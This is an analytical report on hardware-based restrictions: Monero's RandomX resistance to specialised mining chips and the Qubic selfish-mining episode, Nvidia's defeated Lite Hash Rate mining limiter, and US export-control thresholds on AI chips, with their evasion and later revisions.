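The X9's lead is probably larger per dollar than per joule. AMD launched the 9950X at $649, or about $24 for each thousand attempts per second at full power. Matching one X9 takes 37 of these processors, which cost about $24,000 without motherboards or memory, or $37,000 as complete computers at an assumed $1,000 each. If the X9 sold for $6,000, a round figure for a machine of its size, it would do four times as much work per dollar as the bare processors and six times as much as the complete computers.

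The dataset also limits the X9. Each attempt makes 16,384 random reads from it, and RandomX's designers calculated that one bank group, an independently working part of a memory chip, can support only about 1,500 attempts per second. Unless the X9 keeps the whole dataset in on-chip memory, it needs about 670 bank groups at once. Bitmain buys memory chips in the same market as computer makers.

At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, someone who already owns computers with limited 9950X processors would pay about $3,300 a year for the power to make a million attempts per second, counting the extra 52 watts. An X9 uses about $1,100 of power a year for the same work. If the machine costs $6,000 and lasts three years, its buyer pays about $3,100 a year for the machine and its power. The two yearly costs are almost equal, so RandomX comes close to the "economic ASIC resistance" that Buterin described in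 2014, though with a much thinner margin than Ethash had when the Antminer E3 arrived.

### RandomX v2

In 2019 RandomX's designers set the length of each program at 256 instructions, partly because a fast CPU could run through them once in about the time a memory access took, 50 to 100 nanoseconds. Processors have since become considerably faster, but memory latency has barely improved. A modern core therefore probably spends part of each pass waiting for memory while still using power. A custom chip built from slower cores can avoid this waste.

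The second version of the puzzle gives the CPU more to do. SChernykh lists four changes:

- Each program has 384 instructions instead of 256.
- The CPU requests data from the dataset two passes ahead instead of one.
- Sixteen AES operations mix the floating-point registers at the end of every pass.
- The rounding mode, which many CPUs are slow to change, changes a sixteenth as often.

Each attempt now takes 6.8 million operations, up 53% from 4.5 million. Hash rates under the two versions are not comparable, so SChernykh compares operations per joule instead. The gain ranges from 16% on a 2015 Intel laptop chip to 65% on one of AMD's newest laptop chips. Other users who ran the final code found gains of 14% to 45%.

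Nobody outside Bitmain can say with confidence how v2 would affect the X9. If the machine can store only 256 instructions, it can't mine v2. If it can run the longer programs but gains nothing in efficiency, it drops from 405 attempts per joule to 265, a loss of about a third. The last row of the table assumes this second case.

| Hardware | Power | v1 attempts per joule | v2 attempts per joule | Gain in work per joule |
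|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | 28 W | 236 | 254 | 65% |
| Ryzen AI 9 365 | 28 W | 276 | 283 | 57% |
| Ryzen 9 9950X, full power | 285 W | 95 | 94 | 51% |
| Ryzen 9 9950X, limited | 100 W | 199 | 173 | 33% |
| Ryzen 9 7945HX | 62 W | 318 | 271 | 30% |
| Antminer X9, if v2 brings it no gain | 2,472 W | 405 | 265 | 0% |

In that case the best laptop chips would match or slightly beat the X9 on processor power alone, and the X9's advantage over a limited 9950X would fall from 2.0 to 1.5. If the X9's cores also spend time waiting for memory, v2 would help them too and the gap would narrow less. CoinPro says the X5 and X9 can still mine Monero under v2 but no longer have an excessive advantage, though it gives no measurement. It also quotes an analyst, Hugo Quinteiro, who expects that Bitmain will respond with new optimizations and that Monero's developers will have to keep changing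 the puzzle.

A preprint on Monero's upgrades, *Socio Technical Resilience in Monero*, describes v2 as a defensive response to the X9. The timing fits, since SChernykh was publishing test results in January 2026, a month after the X9 went on sale. v2 is much less disruptive than the forks of 2018 and 2019. It adjusts the puzzle to suit current processors, and it adds little to the work of checking a block, because about nine-tenths of that work is rebuilding pieces of the dataset and v2 needs no more of them than v1.

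Monero.how, a Monero news site, reported in spring 2026 that tevador had released RandomX v2.0. CoinPro dates the release to 25 March. The new version affects miners only once Monero adopts it in a hard fork, though CoinPro writes as if it had already curbed the machines. There is no sign that Monero had adopted it by late October. Monero's next major upgrade, a privacy system called FCMP++, would be a natural time to switch, but it still had no activation date on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures*. Each month of delay gives X9 owners more time to earn back the price of their machines.

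### How much do small rewards explain?

Perhaps RandomX has held off specialized hardware only because Monero pays miners too little for anyone to try hard to build it. Miners receive about 0.65 coins per block, including fees, and a block arrives every two minutes, so they earn about 468 coins a day. TMGM's *Monero Price Forecast* gave a price of $405 for 7 May 2026, which makes that about $190,000 a day, or $69 million a year. In April 2018, Ethereum paid its miners more in an hour than Monero pays in a day.

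The network is correspondingly small. In 2026 its hash rate was around 5.6 billion attempts per second, according to Monero.how. About 280,000 limited 9950X processors could supply that, as could 5,600 X9s, which would draw 14 megawatts and fit in one modest data center. A manufacturer that sold enough X9s to double Monero's hash rate would take in about $34 million at $6,000 each, and that would have to cover chips, memory and assembly as well as engineering.

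A market this small can still cover the cost of designing a chip. If a custom machine mines at a third of the total cost of CPUs, it breaks even once it has displaced CPU mining worth 1.5 times its engineering cost. For the $6.45 million design used earlier, that is $9.7 million of mining, or 51 days of Monero's payments to miners. A design on a process as advanced as AMD's might cost several times more. At $50 million, the chip would have to displace 13 months of mining on the entire network. Still, small rewards probably explain why Bitmain has had the market almost to itself and had little reason to put its best effort into the X5.

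Monero's payments to miners don't explain the size of the advantage. Monero paid about $510,000 a day in April 2018 and about $110,000 in early 2019. Manufacturers built CryptoNight chips at both levels, and Bitmain's Antminer X3 was 44 to 88 times as energy-efficient as graphics cards. Payments in 2026 are between those two figures, and Bitmain is still the leading manufacturer, but its best machine now has an advantage of only two to five times over an up-to-date computer. Most of the difference in advantage must come from the puzzle.

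It is unclear whether that would last for a coin as rich as Bitcoin. The memory traffic alone wouldn't protect it. Each attempt moves 1 MiB from the dataset, which by Ren and Devadas's estimates would take a custom chip about 0.3 millijoules, while a limited 9950X uses 5 millijoules for the whole attempt. A chip that used no energy on arithmetic could therefore be about 16 times as efficient as the CPU. The same reasoning gave a ceiling of only about 1.7 times for Ethash. The rest of RandomX's resistance depends on how cheaply somebody else can build a processor for random programs, and Bitmain improved on its own result 2.6-fold in a little over two years.

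### Qubic

A puzzle that runs best on ordinary computers also lets miners move their hash rate to wherever it earns the most. In the summer of 2025, Qubic, a separate blockchain project, took advantage of this by paying CPU owners in its own token to mine Monero through its pool. The miners needed no new hardware and could leave at any time.

Qubic announced that it controlled 51% of Monero's hash rate. It could cause trouble even without a majority because it used selfish mining, in which a pool that finds a block keeps it secret and continues mining on top of it. When the rest of the network catches up, the pool publishes its hidden blocks, and if its chain is longer, everyone else's recent blocks become worthless. This reorganization can also undo payments that had seemed final.

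On 12 August Qubic replaced six blocks in a row with roughly 36% of the hash rate, according to Coinspeaker's *Monero Goes 36 Hours Safe After Qubic Selfish Mining Attacks*. The network discarded 60 blocks during the disruption. Experts advised recipients to wait at least ten more blocks before trusting a payment. A later reorganization made that wait look too short, replacing 18 blocks and voiding 118 transactions. One observer found that nearly 30% of blocks over 24 hours had been abandoned (Protos' *Qubic voids over 100 Monero transactions with longest ever ‘reorg’* collects these reports).

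Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic’s Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, reconstructed the campaign using data from Monero nodes and Qubic itself. They identified ten periods consistent with Qubic withholding blocks and releasing them strategically. Qubic's average share in those periods was 23% to 34%, and they did not observe Qubic holding a sustained majority.

Lee and Kim also found that the attack should have cost Qubic money. In the classical model, a selfish miner who loses every tie profits only with more than a third of the hash rate. With 30%, such a miner earns about 27% of the rewards. Their second model, fitted to Qubic's cautious way of releasing blocks, also predicted a loss. Qubic may have valued the publicity, or the effect on its token, more than the lost coins. A company or state trying to disrupt a network would also accept a loss, so a defence that relies on attacks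 being unprofitable offers little protection against either.

Matching 30% of Monero's hash rate would take about 84,000 limited 9950X processors, which would cost $55 million to buy, but Qubic only had to outbid Monero for the use of machines that people already owned. At the May 2026 price, miners with 30% of the network earn about $57,000 a day. Joel Valenzuela, of the rival coin Dash, argued that Monero's resistance to ASICs leaves it more exposed to this kind of economic attack (Mugglehead's *Monero debates security overhaul after Qubic mining threat*). Valenzuela has an interest in the matter, but Zcash's Wilcox and others described the same mechanism in 2018, and Qubic was a large example of it.

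Monero's community discussed several remedies. One was to adopt Dash's ChainLocks, in which a randomly chosen group of servers approves the first valid block it sees, so that a longer chain mined in secret and released later cannot replace it. Another was merge-mining with Bitcoin, which lets one machine mine both coins at once. This would protect Monero with a much larger pool of hardware, but both coins must use the same puzzle, so Monero would have to give up RandomX and hand its mining to the owners of Bitcoin ASICs.

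## Nvidia's limit on mining with gaming cards, 2021 to 2022

Ethash and RandomX were designed to let ordinary chips mine about as well as custom ones. Nvidia, the main maker of graphics cards, instead tried to make an ordinary chip worse at mining. In February 2021 it halved the speed at which a new gaming card could mine Ethereum, without slowing its other tasks. Within fifteen months, miners could run most of the cards Nvidia had limited at full speed.

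### Separating miners from gamers

Ethereum's price reached a record that winter, and an RTX 3090 graphics card earned its owner about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and few reached shops.

On 18 February, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the RTX 3060, due a week later, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Miners could instead buy a separate line of cards, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), which could not produce graphics.

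Nvidia also stood to gain from this separation. When the previous mining boom ended, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt sales of new ones. A CMP could never be resold as a gaming card. Nvidia had first tried a CMP line in 2017. According to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, senior managers had wanted to capture demand from miners while protecting the gaming business. Miners bought gaming cards anyway, and Nvidia could not track which cards they bought. The company paid a $5.5 million penalty for not telling investors that mining was a significant factor in its gaming growth.

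The new CMPs were poor value unless they were cheap. The best, the 90HX, made 86 MH/s on 320 watts. A tuned RTX 3080 made 98 MH/s on 224 watts, or 1.6 times as much work per joule, though this compares miners' tuned results with Nvidia's official rating. Smith and Cutress estimated that the 90HX would be worth buying only at around $600. Buyers also could not resell it to gamers later. The CMPs' appeal therefore depended on the limit on gaming cards working, since an RTX 3080 at half speed makes only 49 MH/s.

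### Recognizing one computation among many

Nvidia put the detection into the driver, the program through which a computer's operating system controls the card. The driver slowed the card when it detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining, which Wuebbling did not name. Ethash makes a steady stream of pseudo-random reads from a dataset of several gigabytes, which is unusual, and a reader commenting on Smith and Cutress's article guessed that Nvidia was looking for that memory pattern. The reader pointed out that Ethereum could change its puzzle only through a hard fork, so Nvidia's target would not keep changing as computer viruses do.

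Owners could have bypassed the mining detection by writing their own driver, so Nvidia also restricted which drivers the card would run. According to HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*, the firmware, which is code stored on the card, accepted only drivers with the right cryptographic signature. Nvidia's head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, wrote that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

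Billy Tallis, another commenter, thought the lock was the easier part. A chip can easily measure whether it is running above its rated speed, but working out a program's purpose is "an entirely different kind of problem". A detector that is too broad slows down games or scientific simulations, and one that is too narrow misses some mining. Nvidia could accept a fairly crude detector because, as Tallis noted, few owners of gaming cards used them for general computation.

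The limit also could not reach cards already sold. Their owners had working drivers and could simply decline to update.

### From half speed to full speed

The table follows the limit through its different versions. "Full speed" means the rate at which the same card would mine Ethereum without it.

| Date | Event | Cards affected | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | Nvidia launches the first limited card | RTX 3060 | about 50% |
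| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the complete limit | RTX 3060, in some configurations | 100% |
| Spring 2021 | Nvidia reinstates the limit in a new driver | RTX 3060 | about 50% |
| Late May 2021 | Nvidia extends the limit to other models | New RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards | about 50% |
| August 2021 | Mining software recovers part of the speed | Limited RTX 30 cards | up to 70% |
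| 7 May 2022 | Mining software recovers all of it | All limited cards except two newer models | 100% |
| Later in May 2022 | Mining software recovers most of it on those two | RTX 3050 and 12 GB RTX 3080 | 90% |
| October 2022 | Nvidia drops the limit from its own driver | RTX 30 series | 100% |

Nvidia itself caused the first failure, less than three weeks after launch. It gave software developers a test driver that lacked much of the limiter, and the cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's signature. Nvidia withdrew it and called the release inadvertent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* contrasted the episode with Del Rizzo's assurance a month earlier and noted that copies were easy to find. The driver had no expiry date, and Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, expected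 miners to be able to use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows and industrial miners mostly used Linux. Some readers suspected that Nvidia had released it on purpose to sell cards to miners, but they offered no evidence.

Nvidia then restored the limit with a new driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. It also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, and Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that their boxes would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate". Over 80% of the gaming cards of that generation that Nvidia shipped in the quarter ending 1 August 2021 had the limit, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*.

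That same August, the makers of the mining program NBMiner released a version that recovered up to 70% of full speed. The RTX 3060 Ti, which had made about 60 MH/s before Nvidia halved its speed, could now make up to 41 (Liu, *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*). Almost nine months later, on 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced that it had recovered full speed (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* noted that the company kept its technique secret, presumably so that Nvidia could not respond.

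By then Nvidia had put a third version of the limiter into two models launched in 2022. NiceHash reached 90% of full speed on those cards within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. A reader pointed out that NBMiner had done the same more than a week earlier.

The limit cost miners money while it lasted. An RTX 3060 Ti bought in late May 2021 mined Ethereum at half speed for two or three months and at up to 70% for most of the next nine. By the time NiceHash restored its full speed, the card had earned about a third less than an unlimited one would have.

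Four months later the Merge ended Ethereum mining, as Shaver recalls in *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*. On 13 October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia's latest driver had dropped the limit without mentioning it in the release notes. An RTX 3080 Ti owner had measured 112 MH/s, double the card's usual speed. For *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, PC Gamer tested the same model on Ethereum Classic and saw a smaller rise, from 75 to 103 MH/s. The card had started at 73% of full speed, so the mining program may already have been avoiding part of the limit. TechPowerUp thought Nvidia was trying to clear old stock, but PC Gamer found this implausible because mining was nowhere near profitable even at full speed.

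### Did more cards reach gamers?

Nobody knows how many cards the limit kept from miners, and Nvidia reported "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its chips. The 80% share of limited cards describes what Nvidia made. Miners could buy those cards as easily as gamers could, so the share doesn't show that most went to gamers, as TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* suggested.

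Nvidia had forecast CMP sales of $400 million for the quarter to 1 August 2021 but sold $266 million. Sales then fell to $105 million and $24 million in the next two quarters. CMP sales for the fiscal year totaled $550 million, against $12.46 billion for the gaming business (NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*). Smith and Cutress had expected the CMPs to be the more successful of the two measures. The partial recovery of the limited cards' mining speed in August 2021 probably hurt CMP sales, since a limited RTX 3080 running at 70% makes 69 MH/s, much closer than before to the 90HX's 86, and keeps its resale value. However, Nvidia was already telling investors that month to expect little more from the line, so miners had evidently lost interest for other reasons as well.

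### Why the limit could not hold

Miners had the cards in their possession, and nobody else could see what the cards were doing. A miner could study a card for months, choose which driver to install and refuse every update. Nvidia could not withdraw a driver from a machine it did not control, so a single mistake by its staff in March 2021 was permanent.

Owners also had a financial reason to keep trying to get around the limit, especially if they had many cards. An RTX 3060 at full speed brought in about $5 a day in profit, by Smith's estimate, so the limit cost its owner at least $2.50 a day. On a farm with 1,000 cards, that is over $900,000 a year. Limited cards were still worth buying for mining. At the list price of $329, an RTX 3060 paid for itself in 66 days at full speed and in a little over four months at half speed. If Ethereum's price held, a miner could buy limited cards, start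 earning immediately and earn more if full speed was later restored.

The break-even condition for custom chips applies here too, with the cost of defeating the limit in place of the engineering cost E. If miners owned 100,000 limited cards, each losing $2.50 a day, removing the limit completely would earn them another $250,000 a day, enough to pay for the $6.45 million chip design of the earlier examples in 26 days. Software is probably cheaper to develop than such a chip, and a successful program can be copied for nothing, while a chipmaker has to pay for silicon for every customer. Smith and Cutress warned in February 2021 that miners had to defeat only one driver to remove the limit from every RTX 3060.

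Nvidia had an unusually easy computation to recognize. Ethash was public, the same for every miner and difficult to change, and most of the cards' legitimate users were playing games. AI chips run a much wider range of programs, many of which use the same matrix arithmetic, so distinguishing permitted from forbidden AI work would be harder.

### What a stronger limit would need

Nvidia has left parts out of gaming cards for China, where US export rules restrict what it may sell. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*, the RTX 4090D had 12.8% fewer processing cores than the ordinary RTX 4090. Software can't restore missing cores, but owners could recover the lost performance by raising the card's power limit and running the remaining cores faster. Its successor, the RTX 5090D, kept all its hardware, but Nvidia cut its rated AI speed by 29%,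 apparently through the driver or firmware. A user on a Chinese forum reported that the card locked itself after three seconds when it detected certain AI or mining work. This was close to Nvidia's 2021 approach, but this time owners could not change the power limit.

Peddie reports in *Second best not good enough, says China* that Nvidia used both methods in the next version, the RTX 5090 D v2. It locked the card's AI speed in firmware, cut its memory from 32 to 24 GB and narrowed the connection to that memory. Physical cuts work without detecting what the card is running, and downloaded software can't undo them. But they also affect every use of the card, including games, whereas the 2021 limiter slowed only mining.

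Researchers have proposed building adjustable limits into the chip's circuits to avoid that trade-off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes circuits that restrict memory bandwidth, among other things, while a program runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that count the work they do, which is easier than recognizing its purpose. These chips would also check digitally signed licences against a key stored in memory that nobody can alter. The paper says researchers still need to find out how owners might get around throttling and how to prevent it. Such circuits would rule out the simplest failure of 2021, a driver that omits the limit, but they have not yet been tested against owners with a comparable incentive to defeat them.

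A manufacturer can also make removing the limit less rewarding. If Nvidia had offered miners a CMP as efficient and as cheap as an unlimited gaming card, they would have had little reason to spend months on the limiter, but the CMP it offered was worse. A smaller slowdown would also have reduced the reward, but it would have deterred fewer miners from buying gaming cards. The events of 2022 provide little evidence on whether the limiter would have lasted longer if removing it had been less profitable, because software had already defeated most of it by the time Ethereum mining ended.

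People who bypassed the limit faced almost no penalties. They were changing the behaviour of cards they had bought, and NiceHash announced its success on Twitter. Export controls on AI chips do carry legal penalties, which seem to make evasion expensive without ending it. The black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which the company may not sell to China, had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Stronger demand for computing power may explain some of that increase. Either way, buyers who will pay that much for a rack have far more reason to defeat a limit inside it than a miner had for $2.50 a day.

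## Export rules that define AI chips by performance numbers

Nvidia's mining limiter had to detect what a card was computing. Since October 2022 the United States has used a simpler method to restrict AI chips. Shipping a chip to China requires an export licence if the chip's performance reaches published thresholds. Officials can check a chip's speed on its data sheet without knowing what it is running. But chip designers can also see the thresholds, and Nvidia announced a product just below them about a month after the rule appeared.

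### Speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth, 2022

The original definition appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, known as BIS, is the US Commerce Department's export office, and it wanted to limit China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A digital chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

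- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
- It could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips, not counting memory.

Multiplying by the number of bits lets regulators compare chips that work at different precisions. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and multiplying the trillions by the bits gives 4,992 in both cases. Its links to other A100s carry 600 GB per second. BIS had evidently set its thresholds to cover this chip.

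Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB per second. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. The H800 also exchanges 128 GB per second with the rest of its server, which brings its total to 528, still under the limit. Nvidia did not change either chip's memory bandwidth or the arithmetic speed that matters for AI.

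The chips remained very good at training. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, BIS itself believed they could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. To cope with the slower links, its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to manage communication.

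### Performance density, 2023

On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the definition in its original rule of 7 October 2022 with one that dropped link speed and used two figures.

Total processing performance (TPP) is almost the same as the old speed figure. It is the chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits per operation, at whichever precision gives the highest result. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. That area includes caches but not separate memory stacks, and covers only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors, typically at 16 nanometres or below.

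For data-center chips going to China, the thresholds worked like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, usually refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence, usually refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | application 25 days before shipping |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | application 25 days before shipping |
| anything lower | anything lower | none |

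The H100, for example, does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its logic die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. It is far over both limits, and so is the H800, which has the same die and arithmetic speed.

BIS added a density threshold because buyers could otherwise have used a larger number of weaker chips. If Nvidia had cut the H100 into four equal pieces, each would have had a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still have been 19.4. Putting the pieces on one circuit board wouldn't have avoided the controls either, since the thresholds apply to the whole board. A designer who wants a low density must slow the chip down or spread its circuits over more silicon, which raises the cost of each operation.

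BIS set a looser rule for gaming chips. Exporters had to submit an application only if a chip's TPP reached 4,800, which covered the RTX 4090 at about 5,290. The RTX 4090D, the version with fewer cores that Nvidia made for China, had a TPP of about 4,710.

### The H20 and the memory rule, 2024

Under the rules in the table, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs no licence if its density is below 3.2, which requires a die of at least 750 mm². Nvidia's H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, on a die the same size as the H100's. That die is almost the largest a factory can print, but the H20 had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

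| Chip | TPP | Density | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The H20 was a severe downgrade for training, since it took almost seven of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. But to generate each word, or piece of a word, with a finished model, a chip reads the whole model from memory and does comparatively little arithmetic on it. An H20 can read a 70 GB model 57 times a second and an H100 only 48 times, so the H20 generates text about 19% faster for a single user. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once or reads long prompts, because arithmetic then becomes the limit.

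Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule counted memory bandwidth. In December 2024 BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI accelerators. A stack needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area exceeds 2 GB per second per square millimetre, a limit that every stack then in production exceeded. Each of the H100's five stacks delivers about 670 GB per second from roughly 110 mm², or about 6 GB per second per square millimetre. To avoid the licence requirement, a stack of that size could deliver no more than about 220 GB per second, a third of the H100 stack's bandwidth.

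The memory rule was aimed at Chinese companies that buy memory stacks for their own accelerators. It didn't cover memory already mounted on a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 until April 2025. The US government then told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip with the same memory or link bandwidth, needed a licence.

### Licences in 2025 and 2026

The thresholds still decide which chips need a licence, but since 2025 government decisions on individual chips have mattered at least as much. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences for the H20 after all. In December President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming refusal for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, and began to consider applications for them case by case. The H200 meets both conditions,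 although its TPP is more than three times the level at which a chip needs a licence.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records that a U.S. House committee released in November, covering licences for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 through May 2026. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

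The government tightened the rules on 19 November 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. Since 2023 these companies had needed a licence to buy restricted chips for their foreign subsidiaries, but they could still rent the chips in other companies' data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centers together, much as the 2023 rule counted chips on one board together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. It also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers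 there might pass the chips on.

### A published number as a target

To earn coins, a mining chip has to compute Ethash or RandomX in full, because the network rejects any other answer. Export thresholds instead limit a few measurements that usually go with being good at AI, so a designer can lower a measurement and keep much of the chip's usefulness. Nvidia cut the H800's link speed by more than half but left its AI arithmetic speed unchanged. The H20 lost most of its arithmetic speed but kept the memory bandwidth that generating text depends on.

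Evasion also costs much less than in mining. A company that wanted to mine Monero after a fork had to design a chip and pay for masks. Nvidia already had the A100 and only needed to sell it with slower links. In the break-even condition, E was close to zero, and S was the demand of the whole Chinese market.

Monero's developers changed their puzzle every six months or so and still saw specialized machines return within ten weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took about a year to respond to the A800 and longer to respond to the H20, and Chinese companies could legally buy the chips in the meantime. Regulators also have to avoid giving buyers too much warning of each revision. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that a six-month delay before the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile factory equipment and parts for supercomputers. Epoch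 AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the time the December 2024 controls took effect.

BIS can't set the numbers once at a cautious level, either. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, argues that a given dangerous capability takes less and less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. To keep restricting the same capability, the controls have to cover more and more products, including ones that most buyers use harmlessly. CNAS proposes building monitors and limits into the chips to avoid this.

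### Thresholds on training compute

Some rules apply the same method to AI models, with thresholds for the total number of operations used in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and removed the control on weights in November 2026. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

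As algorithms become more efficient, a fixed computation threshold can stop covering the capability that led officials to choose it. An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If developers use 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same capability to a third each year. After two years, developers need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which 1,100 H100s can do in the same 290 days.

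Lowering the threshold to keep up with algorithms makes it harder to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) looked for the point at which each way of enforcing an international AI agreement stops working. They concluded that watching known facilities and tracking new chips would still work at lower thresholds, but finding hidden facilities would not. Satellites reliably spot data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The 1,100 chips in the example would use about a tenth of that power.

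### China's own accelerators

A country that can't buy H100s can try to build comparable chips. Chinese companies had plenty of money and customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. At the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for the best model, those chips would sell for up to $30 billion, many times the engineering cost.

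The number of chips is still small compared with Nvidia's, and each chip has less computing power. The table compares the two companies' estimated output for 2026, with computing power measured in H100-equivalents (a chip's TPP divided by the H100's).

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

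Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of about 8,000, half the H100's, on two dies of roughly 400 mm² each. Its density is therefore about 10, compared with 19.4 for the H100, which started shipping in 2022. US and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, out of China. The best process at SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's next generation fits 224 million. Larger dies could make up some of the difference, but more of them come out defective on a less mature process. This is probably why Huawei's new dies are smaller than the 665 mm² dies of the Ascend 910C, its main chip in 2025.

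Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 mostly depend on the old HBM stockpile, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The memory rule pushed Huawei toward the opposite compromise from the H20's, with slower memory that suits the stage when a model reads a prompt, because that stage is mostly arithmetic. The stockpile should run out in 2026. On Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

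Chinese designers both complied with and evaded the 2023 thresholds. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. CSET had warned in 2023 that foundries had no technology for calculating TPP or density from a customer's design files and relied on what the customer told them. BIS had advised foundries to investigate any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but most of the information still came from the designer. Since 2025, manufacturers have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip unless the designer is approved or there is enough evidence otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption.

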